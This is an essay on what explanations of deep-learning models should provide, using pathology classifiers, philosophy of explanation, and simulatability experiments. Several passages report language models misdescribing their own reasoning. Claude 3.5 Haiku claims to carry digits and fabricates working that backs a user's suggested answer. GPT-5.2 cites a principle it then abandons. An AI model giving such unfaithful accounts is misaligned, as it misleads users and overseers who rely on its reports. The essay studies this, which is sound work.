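# What to want from an explanation of a deep-learning model, and whether translation between people and machines can supply it

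## What is there to explain in a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Deep learning arranges those steps in many layers and uses an automatic procedure, called training, to find the numbers that govern them. Such networks classify medical images, write prose and code, and play the board game Go better than any person. Their builders can usually say how often a network gets the right answer, but it is harder to say how it got there. The research that tries to find out is called interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing only records their outputs.

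Suppose a network labels microscope slides of tissue as cancerous or healthy. A doctor who has to act on the label wants to know what it depends on. It might depend on glands that have fused together, which she would herself count as a sign of cancer, or on a bluish tint that staining can leave on a slide, which has nothing to do with the patient. Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave this example in *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, an interview in Quanta Magazine. She had helped devise a method for testing classifiers for such concepts.

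### Weights and activations

What reaches the network is a list of numbers. A colour image 300 pixels wide and 300 high comes to 270,000 of them, since each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers of its own, the weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and applies some simple rule to each total, for instance replacing it with zero if it is negative. In symbols,

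*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of pixel values, *W* the table of weights, *b* a list of constants that training also finds, and σ the simple rule. The list *h* holds the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to *h* with different weights, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, which the hospital reads as the probability of cancer. (Real image networks reuse weights across the image and add other refinements, but the arithmetic is of this sort.)

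Training sets the weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on slides that pathologists have already labelled, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, training stops and the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for every slide.

### Representations and directions

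A representation is a pattern in a network's activations that carries information about something, which later layers can use. For example, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search tool that pathologists could use to find past cases resembling a new one. A network turns each tissue image into 128 numbers, called an embedding, and the tool treats them as the coordinates of a point. Images that look alike have points close together, so the tool finds similar cases by finding the nearest points.

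Once an image is represented as a point, a change in one of its properties can be represented as a movement. The best-known example comes from words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 finding that subtracting the embedding of "queen" from that of "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". So adding one fixed list of numbers to "king" gives a point near "queen", and adding the same list to "man" gives a point near "woman". Such a list is a direction. Cai and colleagues obtained one for fused glands and attached it to a slider. When the pathologist moves the slider, the search point moves along that direction, and the tool returns images more likely to contain fused glands.

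A direction can also be used to measure how strongly a slide shows a property. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values 3 and 1 for some slide, and the direction for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A second slide with activations 1 and 0.5 scores 1.0, so by this measure it shows less of the property. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

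The formula above partly explains why a network would store properties as directions. Each total that the next layer computes is a weighted sum of activations, so the layer can pick up a property that lies along a direction in a single step. This doesn't require any single activation to stand for a single property, and often none does. Individual positions in a layer, which researchers call neurons, frequently respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. One explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways too.

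They are equally cautious about directions in general, which they treat as an approximation that holds in some settings. Networks do not represent every property as a direction. Lee and colleagues list the exceptions: some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some place the numbers they add on a spiral. Even the word arithmetic was less reliable than its fame suggests. One widely used set of word embeddings scored 75% on an early test of analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

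Whether researchers find a direction for a property can also depend on how they describe the property. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on records of Othello games and tried to read the board position off its activations using weighted sums. They first tried to classify each piece as black or white, and were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move. The information had been along a direction all along, but they had first looked for it under a different description.

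### Opacity

Kim mentions in the interview with Quanta Magazine that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers these models highly interpretable already because anyone can look up the value at every node. LeCun is right about the access. No neuroscientist can read the state of every cell in a brain, let alone change one at will and run the same thought again. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from this complete access and admit that they cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

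A trained network is hard to explain partly because nobody wrote the procedure it follows. In an ordinary program, a programmer chose the steps and can say what each one is for. In a network, the programmer wrote the training procedure, which can be short. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough for a network that learns to recognise objects. We can fully understand those lines, but the millions of weights that training produces are harder to understand because the programmer chose none of them.

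The numbers also come without labels. Unlike a column headed "age" in a hospital database, the 57th activation in the twelfth layer has no heading, and there is no one to ask what the heading should be.

Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* takes its definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Opacity on this account is a relation between a process and a person, so the same classifier may be more opaque to a doctor than to an engineer. The definition also explains why a printout of every weight would not help either of them much, since they would still not know which numbers matter, or for what.

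A network's size makes it harder to explain. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considers a strict standard under which a model is transparent only if a person could work through every calculation it makes in reasonable time. A million multiplications, at one a second, would take more than eleven days without a break, and the person would then have the output but probably no better idea of how the glands affected it. Lipton adds that large linear models and deep decision trees, which people often recommend as interpretable alternatives, can fail the same test.

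Lillicrap and Kording suspect that, for hard tasks, better methods may not remove this difficulty. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose one. No one has found a comparably short recipe for Go or for recognising everyday objects in photographs, and researchers who tried to shrink object-recognition networks could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the world is full of particulars (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them), and that a network that copes with the world has to store a great many of them. This seems a good argument against expecting a description that is both short and complete, but it has much less force against the doctor, who asks about only two properties. Methods have also improved since 2019 and now extract millions of candidate representations from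 large models, though Barez and colleagues still open their survey by conceding that we do not understand how these networks work.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) object to the idea that networks have become too complex to explain. They argue that if an output follows from a set of premises, those premises explain it, and that adding more premises makes the explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. This is right as far as it goes, but the difficulty lies in using the explanation. A doctor who receives several million correct multiplications has an explanation of the network's label but can't do anything with it.

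### What the doctor sees and what the model receives

Human phenomenology is how objects, qualities and reasons appear from a person's own point of view. The doctor who looks at the slide sees glands, some round and separate, some run together. She also sees the bluish tint but disregards it. The pathologists who worked with Cai and colleagues spoke of "sheets", of a "rosette", of tissue that looked "silky", and one of them wanted to focus on inflammation at one moment and on everything around it the next. They see the tissue already sorted into things, and they see some of those things as reasons for a diagnosis.

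The model receives a list of pixel values. The list doesn't mark where one gland stops and another begins, or identify the glands as evidence and the tint as a side effect of how the laboratory prepared the slide. Suppose one hospital's slides are bluer than the rest and that hospital happens to treat more cancer patients. Training will then strengthen weights that respond to blue, because responding to blue reduces the error on the training slides, just as responding to fused glands would.

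Pathologists routinely colour tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, but the results vary between laboratories. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* attributes this to differences in staining protocols, reagent concentrations and scanners. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured how much such differences affect a network's representations. They ran ten foundation models, large networks that turn tissue images into embeddings on which others build classifiers, on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its medical centre. In nine of the ten models, more neighbours shared the centre than the cancer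 type. From the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

That a network represents the medical centre does not prove that a diagnosis depends on it. So de Jong and colleagues also looked at mistakes. They used a classifier that labels an image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, which allowed them to identify the very images that had misled it. Had the centre made no difference, about one in five of those images would have come from the same centre as the image in question. For Phikon-v2, among the closest neighbours, it was more than 95%. (A medical centre leaves other traces besides the tint, its scanner among them, so the result does not single out the stain.)

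*HERO* (2026), a paper on a more recent pathology model, concludes that any classifier built on such embeddings inherits whatever they contain about stain and scanner. Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a comparison of seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, accuracy dropped by 6–10% even for the best on slides stained at different institutions. Adding a few outside slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

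### Outputs, behaviour, internal states

As Erasmus and colleagues set out, an explanation has something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. With a trained network, it is easy to be vague about what one wants explained.

The doctor with a patient in front of her wants to know why the classifier labelled this slide cancerous, which is a question about one output. The hospital considering buying the classifier wants to know whether it relies on fused glands in general, which is a question about a pattern of behaviour. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call these explanations local and global, and warn that local explanations of two images in the same class may contradict each other. A global explanation doesn't settle the local question either, because a classifier could rely on fused glands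 for nearly every slide but on the tint for this patient's. Research on internal mechanisms has the same division. Barez and colleagues describe some studies that trace how a network arrives at its answer to a single query, and others that look for the components that suffice for a capability across a set of queries.

An engineer may instead ask about an internal state, such as what, if anything, a particular pattern of activations in the twelfth layer represents. The question makes sense even before anyone knows whether the pattern affects the label.

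One can also ask why the classifier came to rely on the tint. The answer will involve the training slides and the course of training, and may leave out the computation inside the finished network entirely. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this kind of explanation, arguing that the rules of learning are much simpler than the networks they produce.

Finally, a medical researcher may care little about the classifier and want to know what it reveals about cancer. Greif distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents in the world, and points out that resolving one need not resolve the other. Lipton describes a case that shows how dangerous it can be to confuse them. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This fit the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But it would have been dangerous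 to read the prediction as the effect of asthma on people with pneumonia, since a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma lower priority.

The things to explain here are a network's outputs, patterns of behaviour and internal states; training and the world matter only where they bear on these. People want three things from an explanation, and the three can conflict. Predictive justification gives the doctor grounds for relying on a label, or for forecasting what the classifier will do with the next slide. A causal story identifies the internal states that produced the label, and someone can test it by changing those states and watching the result. Human-usable concepts, such as "fused gland", are ones the doctor can recognise in new cases and reason with.

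## What should an explanation of a model do?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what makes an explanation succeed, and each of the three goals has support from one of their accounts.

### Expectations, causes and questions

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature and the facts of the situation. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. Anyone who knew the law and the facts in advance could have expected the bearing to move. Hempel later allowed for laws that only make an event probable. For instance, a mutated BRCA1 gene raises the risk of breast cancer, so it can help explain why a patient who carries it has the disease. Predictive justification is close to Hempel's idea. If the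 doctor knows that the classifier has agreed with pathologists on nearly all slides like this one, she has grounds for expecting its next label to be right.

But reasons to expect something do not always explain it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recall a well-known objection about a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. We can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but nobody thinks that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

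Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that an explanation has to show how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel out. In James Woodward's 2003 account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to eight metres, but the pole stays the same height when the shadow shrinks as noon approaches. We can ask the same sort of question about the classifier, such as whether it would still have labelled the slide cancerous if the slide had been less blue. An engineer can find out by changing the tint and running the classifier again.

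Bas van Fraassen objected that philosophers had left out the person who asks. He treated an explanation as an answer to a question, and thought that what counts as an answer depends on the context. A doctor who asks why the classifier labelled a slide cancerous may want to know why it didn't label the slide healthy, or why it labelled this slide cancerous but the next slice of the same tissue healthy. Fused glands may answer the first question, but not the second if both slices contain them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller's survey of social science research, describes everyday explanation similarly. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect to hear one or two causes chosen to suit them. By this standard, even a true explanation fails if the doctor cannot use its terms.

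Schuster and Boge conclude that one phenomenon can have several good explanations, and that which one to prefer depends on the context. This seems right, and it helps with some disputes. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that researchers who disagree about whether a network explains vision may only be disagreeing about what an explanation is. But this view helps less when one person demands several things of an explanation at once, as the doctor does.

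### Do networks already have explanations?

Erasmus and colleagues think that the familiar accounts of explanation apply unchanged to networks. Their example is an 18-layer classifier that sorts mammograms into four categories by breast density. In a hospital trial, it agreed with the experts 90% of the time. An explanation of one of its outputs in Hempel's sense lists the pixel values, all the weights, and the rule that the classifier picks the most probable category, and the output follows from these. An explanation of why the classifier is usually right cites the training procedure and the 41,479 mammograms in the training set, which together make high accuracy probable. A causal explanation in Salmon's sense describes how signals pass from node to node until they reach the output.

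Erasmus and colleagues think a network's size harms only understanding, which depends partly on the person and what she already knows. They therefore define interpretation as replacing one explanation with another that is easier to understand. Sometimes the new explanation can cover less. If a network outputs the absolute value of any number, a person who only enters positive numbers needs only the rule that the output equals the input. The new explanation can also be an approximation, such as a small decision tree that agrees with the network most of the time. Or it can replace a meaningless term with a meaningful one, such as "variable *v*" with "white tissue on the mammogram".

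Schuster and Boge doubt that a network instantiates a law. Their doubt is reasonable, since a table of weights describes only one network, whereas the law about magnets covers every magnet. Erasmus and colleagues could fall back on the causal version of their argument, which needs no law. But even if one grants their whole argument, it replaces the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability with one between accuracy and understandability. When researchers convert a useful network into a decision tree, the tree tends to be very large, and a smaller tree matches the network less well. Erasmus and colleagues also concede that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding what makes explanations understandable, which their theory leaves open.

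This shift is still useful because it supplies a test for any simple account offered to the doctor. An interpretation must cover fewer cases than the explanation it replaces, approximate that explanation, or restate it in other terms. A story that has no such relation to the network's computation is not an interpretation of the network, even if it is satisfying.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given 36 + 59, the model answers 95. When asked how it got there, it describes the method taught in school: 6 and 9 make 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

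The researchers traced which internal representations led to the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other determines its last digit, using a representation that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Both paths are needed to give 95, and they are enough if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, because any such range, say 88 to 97, includes exactly one number that ends in 5.

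The same last-digit representation was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the representation for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if this representation controls the last digit.

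That swap would not persuade someone who believed that the model carries, because 9 + 9 carries a one too. A more telling test would be to swap in a representation for 1 and 1 while the model adds 36 and 59. If the model carried, the carried one would disappear along with the 5, and the answer would be 82. If a separate path estimates the size of the sum, the answer should stay in the nineties, at 92.

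Other models also provide evidence. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a model in which some components approximate the size of a sum while others work out remainders, such as the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit. The model's provisional answer partway through its layers was often within 10 of the correct one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, that track the last digit and the tens digit on sums of numbers up to 99.

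So there are two accounts of how Haiku got 95, and they do well on different goals.

| Goal | "It carried the one" | Two parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive justification | Strong for this sum, misleading about harder ones | Weak for this sum, some guide to likely errors |
| Causal story | False | Supported by interventions, but incomplete |
| Human-usable concepts | Familiar from school | Easy in summary, hard in full detail |

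The carrying account justifies the answer well even though it is false of the model. It amounts to a proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and a proof is valid however the answer was reached. It is a poorer guide to what the model will do next. A person who carries can, with patience, add numbers of any length, so a user who believes the account may rely on the model for twenty-digit sums, although nothing about the two paths supports doing so. The two accounts also imply different mistakes. Forgetting to carry gives 85, which is ten too low, whereas a bad estimate of the size could give either 85 or 105.

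If the question is what function the model computes, the carrying account can reasonably be defended as true at a higher level of description, since both methods compute the same sums. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, points out that a computer can calculate factorials by two different routines, and that a scientist whose climate model needs factorials has no reason to care which one it uses. But the user asked how the model got its answer, and Sullivan agrees that answering a question about implementation requires knowing the implementation.

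### Where the goals conflict

The carrying account shows that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. This does little harm with 36 + 59, because anyone can check the sum, but Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case where it could do more. They gave Haiku a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, the number that leads to 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, and when the researchers suggested a different answer, the working ended at that one instead. A user who read the working would think it independently confirmed her result, but it does not show how the model reached its answer and therefore does not justify it.

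Lipton remarks that people, too, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another, yet we accept each other's explanations. This is a fair warning against demanding more of machines than of people, but it does not make the model's working on the cosine any more reliable.

A faithful account, for its part, may be too long for anyone to follow. Schuster and Boge present the choice as a minimisation problem, an idea they take from Anders Søgaard. Let *f* be the network and *g* a simpler account of it. The best *g* is the one that gives the lowest value of

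*D*(*f*, *g*) + λ · *S*(*g*),

where *D* measures how far *g* departs from *f*, *S* is the size of *g*, and λ is the weight one puts on brevity. Suppose that *D* is the percentage of slides on which the two disagree and *S* is the number of rules. A decision tree with 1,000 rules disagrees with the classifier on 4% of slides, and the single rule "fused glands mean cancer" disagrees on 15%. If λ is 0.001, the tree scores 5 and beats the single rule, which scores about 15. If λ is 0.05, the tree scores 54 and the single rule wins. If λ is zero, nothing can beat the network itself, copied out in full.

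The formula does not set λ, which depends on who wants the explanation. A doctor with one patient to treat will put much more weight on brevity than an engineer debugging the classifier. The formula can also give a false explanation a good score if *D* compares only outputs. Carrying would then score almost perfectly as an account of how Haiku adds, because it is short and gives the same sums. *D* would have to compare the internal steps as well to show that this account is false.

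People can predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. Someone who has watched Haiku add a few hundred pairs of small numbers can confidently predict its next answer without knowing anything about its internals. Colaço and colleagues discuss an example from neuroscience. Deep networks are much better than traditional models at predicting how neurons in the visual system will respond to new images, but researchers still disagree about whether the networks explain how that system works.

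An explanation may also describe a mechanism correctly and still be of little use for predicting what the model will do. Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate in others. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic hopes that seeing a model's mechanisms will let people check whether it deserves their trust. The cosine problem gives that hope some support, but such a check covers only the cases someone has traced.

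Less obviously, an explanation can use concepts people understand and still miss the causes of the model's behavior. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic method for naming groups of internal representations and tests it on about 200 addition problems. The method produced names such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". Almost none of the names referred to a step in the arithmetic, such as estimating the size of the sum or looking up its last digit. The names still scored well on standard measures of how well a label fits.

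None of these conflicts is logically necessary. The two-path account of addition is short, uses plain terms, and is true as far as the interventions show. But the researchers chose this example from their successes. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and stress that even their successful diagrams simplify what happens in the model.

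### Simpler models and smaller demands

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the conflict by using interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high, instead of explaining opaque ones. Erasmus and colleagues cite her for the point that simpler models may be just as accurate for some tasks. If a hospital makes its decisions with a short list of rules, the list itself explains them, and there is no discrepancy *D*. This is good advice wherever a simple model performs as well, which is more likely with a table of blood tests than with images, because even a simple rule about fused glands can't be applied until something has found the glands among the pixels.

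Simple models can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The weight for vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. One likely reason is that frail people get vaccinated more often, so vaccination serves as a sign of frailty when the model has no other. A doctor could read every weight in the model, see a positive one for vaccination, and wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

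Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she objects in *Against Interpretability* (2019) that the search for a definition treats making networks more transparent as the only way to solve the problems of opacity, when there are others. A hospital worried about the bluish tint, for example, could run the classifier on slides from several laboratories and compare the error rates. The results would give it grounds for relying on the classifier, or for not buying it, without an explanation of how it works internally. Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but they do not think it makes the definitions pointless.

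What an explanation should do depends on why people want interpretability, and Lipton finds many reasons in the literature. They include trust, the discovery of causes, reliable performance in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. In each case, the score a model optimises in training leaves out something people care about. An employer may want a hiring model to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but lawfulness and ethics are hard to express as a number.

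Some of these aims don't require looking inside the model. Lipton notes that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, showing that it is accurate should be enough. If trust means willingness to hand over control, one also has to know which cases the model gets wrong. A hospital loses nothing by relying on a classifier that errs only on slides that doctors also find difficult, but it has to supervise one that errs on slides they find easy. The hospital can also measure these errors without looking inside the model. For fairness, Lipton argues, people who want to contest a decision need clear reasons that someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. An error rate cannot supply those reasons, so fairness requires an explanation that is both faithful and understandable.

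Schuster and Boge point out that it is unclear when test evidence is sufficient and diverse enough to justify trust in a model. A hospital that has tested the classifier on slides from ten laboratories may still find that it fails on slides from an eleventh. If the hospital knew that the classifier depends on the tint, it would know which laboratories to worry about. Krishnan's argument therefore seems strongest where the conditions of use are stable and can be sampled.

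### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Sullivan argues that a medical researcher who wants to learn about a disease from a classifier needs, above all, evidence that connects the model to the world. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and holds that it limits understanding more than the model's opacity does.

She starts with a fully transparent model. In 1971, Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. Anyone can follow the procedure by hand, and it shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. But it did not explain segregation in any real city until there was evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Limited evidence of this came two decades later.

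Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy (at least on white skin, which made up most of its training data). Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests patients had did not help identify those with the condition. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is unclear how much the network reveals about disease.

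The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it was 91% accurate for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, and Sullivan cites other research as evidence against the theory. She concludes that, despite its accuracy, this network gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. The three networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain the difference between them.

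Sullivan argues that a model can still contribute to an explanation once the link is in place, in reply to the objection that the outside evidence then does all the explaining. Schelling's checkerboard shows why a population with certain preferences is likely to become segregated, which one would not learn just from knowing the preferences.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers cannot look for evidence about the link without some idea of what the model has picked up. Sullivan accepts this up to a point. She thinks researchers need to know broadly how a model works, and that maps of the image regions that most affected an output usually give enough information. Such maps can show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. So her argument requires at least a rough causal account of the network. A researcher who hoped to learn about cancer from a classifier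 that responds to the bluish tint would first have to discover that it responds to the tint, and she could not learn this from medical evidence about glands.

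## Do explanations help people predict a model and know when to rely on it?

Predictive justification is the easiest of the three goals to measure, because predictions turn out right or wrong. But it covers two questions: whether the label in front of the doctor is likely to be correct, and what the classifier would do if the slide were different, for example less blue. Answering one doesn't answer the other. If a classifier calls every bluish slide cancerous, anyone who knows this can predict its labels on bluish slides perfectly, but many of those labels will be wrong. The doctor may also know that a classifier has a good track record without knowing how a change of dye would affect its labels.

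### Measuring what an explanation adds

Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 to judge explanations by this standard, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the proposal into a controlled experiment. In their forward test, a participant studies some inputs along with the model's outputs and then predicts the outputs for new inputs. She goes back to the same examples, now with explanations attached, and predicts again. In their counterfactual test, she sees one input and its output and predicts what the model will do with an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The value of the explanation is the difference:

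gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases where the model was right against those where it was wrong. Otherwise a participant could score well by working out the correct answer and assuming the model would give it.

An explanation can also raise the score by revealing the answer. Suppose a colleague of the doctor guesses the classifier's labels for 100 slides, and gets 60 right from the slides alone but 87 when each slide comes with a sentence of explanation. Many of those sentences read "cancerous, because the glands are fused", so she can get the label by repeating the first word.

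Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, control for this by checking whether a predictor who sees only the explanation, without the input, can name the output. Say this works for 80 of the 100 explanations. In that group, the colleague's correct guesses rise from 48 to 76, a gain of 35 points. In the other 20 they fall from 12 to 11, a loss of 5 points. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight:

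½ × (35 − 5) = 15 points.

The adjustment nearly halves the gain. The two separate figures are even more informative, because they show that these explanations helped only where they gave away the label. It is a mistake to count repeating a leaked label as understanding, but leaking is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one set of common-sense questions and about 97% in a set of sentence pairs.

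### Early tests with people

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates and collected more than 2,100 of their predictions about two kinds of classifier. One judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Only two of the five kinds of explanation tested clearly helped. LIME, which approximates a network near one input by a simple weighted sum and displays the weights, raised the students' accuracy on the census records by 11 points, from about 71%. Explanations that showed the most similar stored case raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points.

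Even these results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold we would expect one to pass by luck. The students' ratings of an explanation also did not predict whether it helped them. They rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it brought no clear improvement. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they like the classifier's explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations work.

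### When a language model explains itself

Users can ask a language model for its reasons. As the addition of 36 and 59 showed, the answer may misdescribe the model's computation, but it could still help someone predict what the model will do next. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that such explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suspect that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

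The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 language models short descriptions drawn from seven datasets. In one, a model reads about a patient's age, chest pain and test results, says whether the patient has heart disease, and gives its reasons. A second model then predicts what the first will say about another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects. Over 7,000 such pairs, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that gave them. Mayne and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

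normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ the accuracy with them. If a predictor went from 80% to 86%, for instance, the explanations would have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. The measured values ran from 11% to 36.5%.

This does not show that the explanations describe how the models decided. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer to the same question. A model's own explanations helped predictors more in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so an outsider could have supplied most of what helped the predictors.

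The average also hides the explanations that misled all five predictors, which made up between 5% and 15% of the total, depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

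All the predictors in that experiment were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people as well. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to a related question. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700, which may be due to chance. Models given the same task gained far more, about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one, although they could decline to guess and the explanations may have made them more likely to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Gains for models are therefore poor evidence that explanations help people.

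The participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation said that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to work out GPT-4's answer to a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, participants had to guess.

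In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by looking for odd behaviour in answers to real users' prompts. One user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. It did so in only 1 of 30 after the researchers' system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so it had apparently relied on the original names more than on the arithmetic.

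Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked predictors whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictors saw the original conversation, with or without the model's own explanation of what it had done. For both models tested this way, the explanations helped none of the five predictors. The researchers then trained the models on findings from earlier investigations to improve their explanations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's activations, including verbalizers, which describe activations in ordinary language, did not help either.

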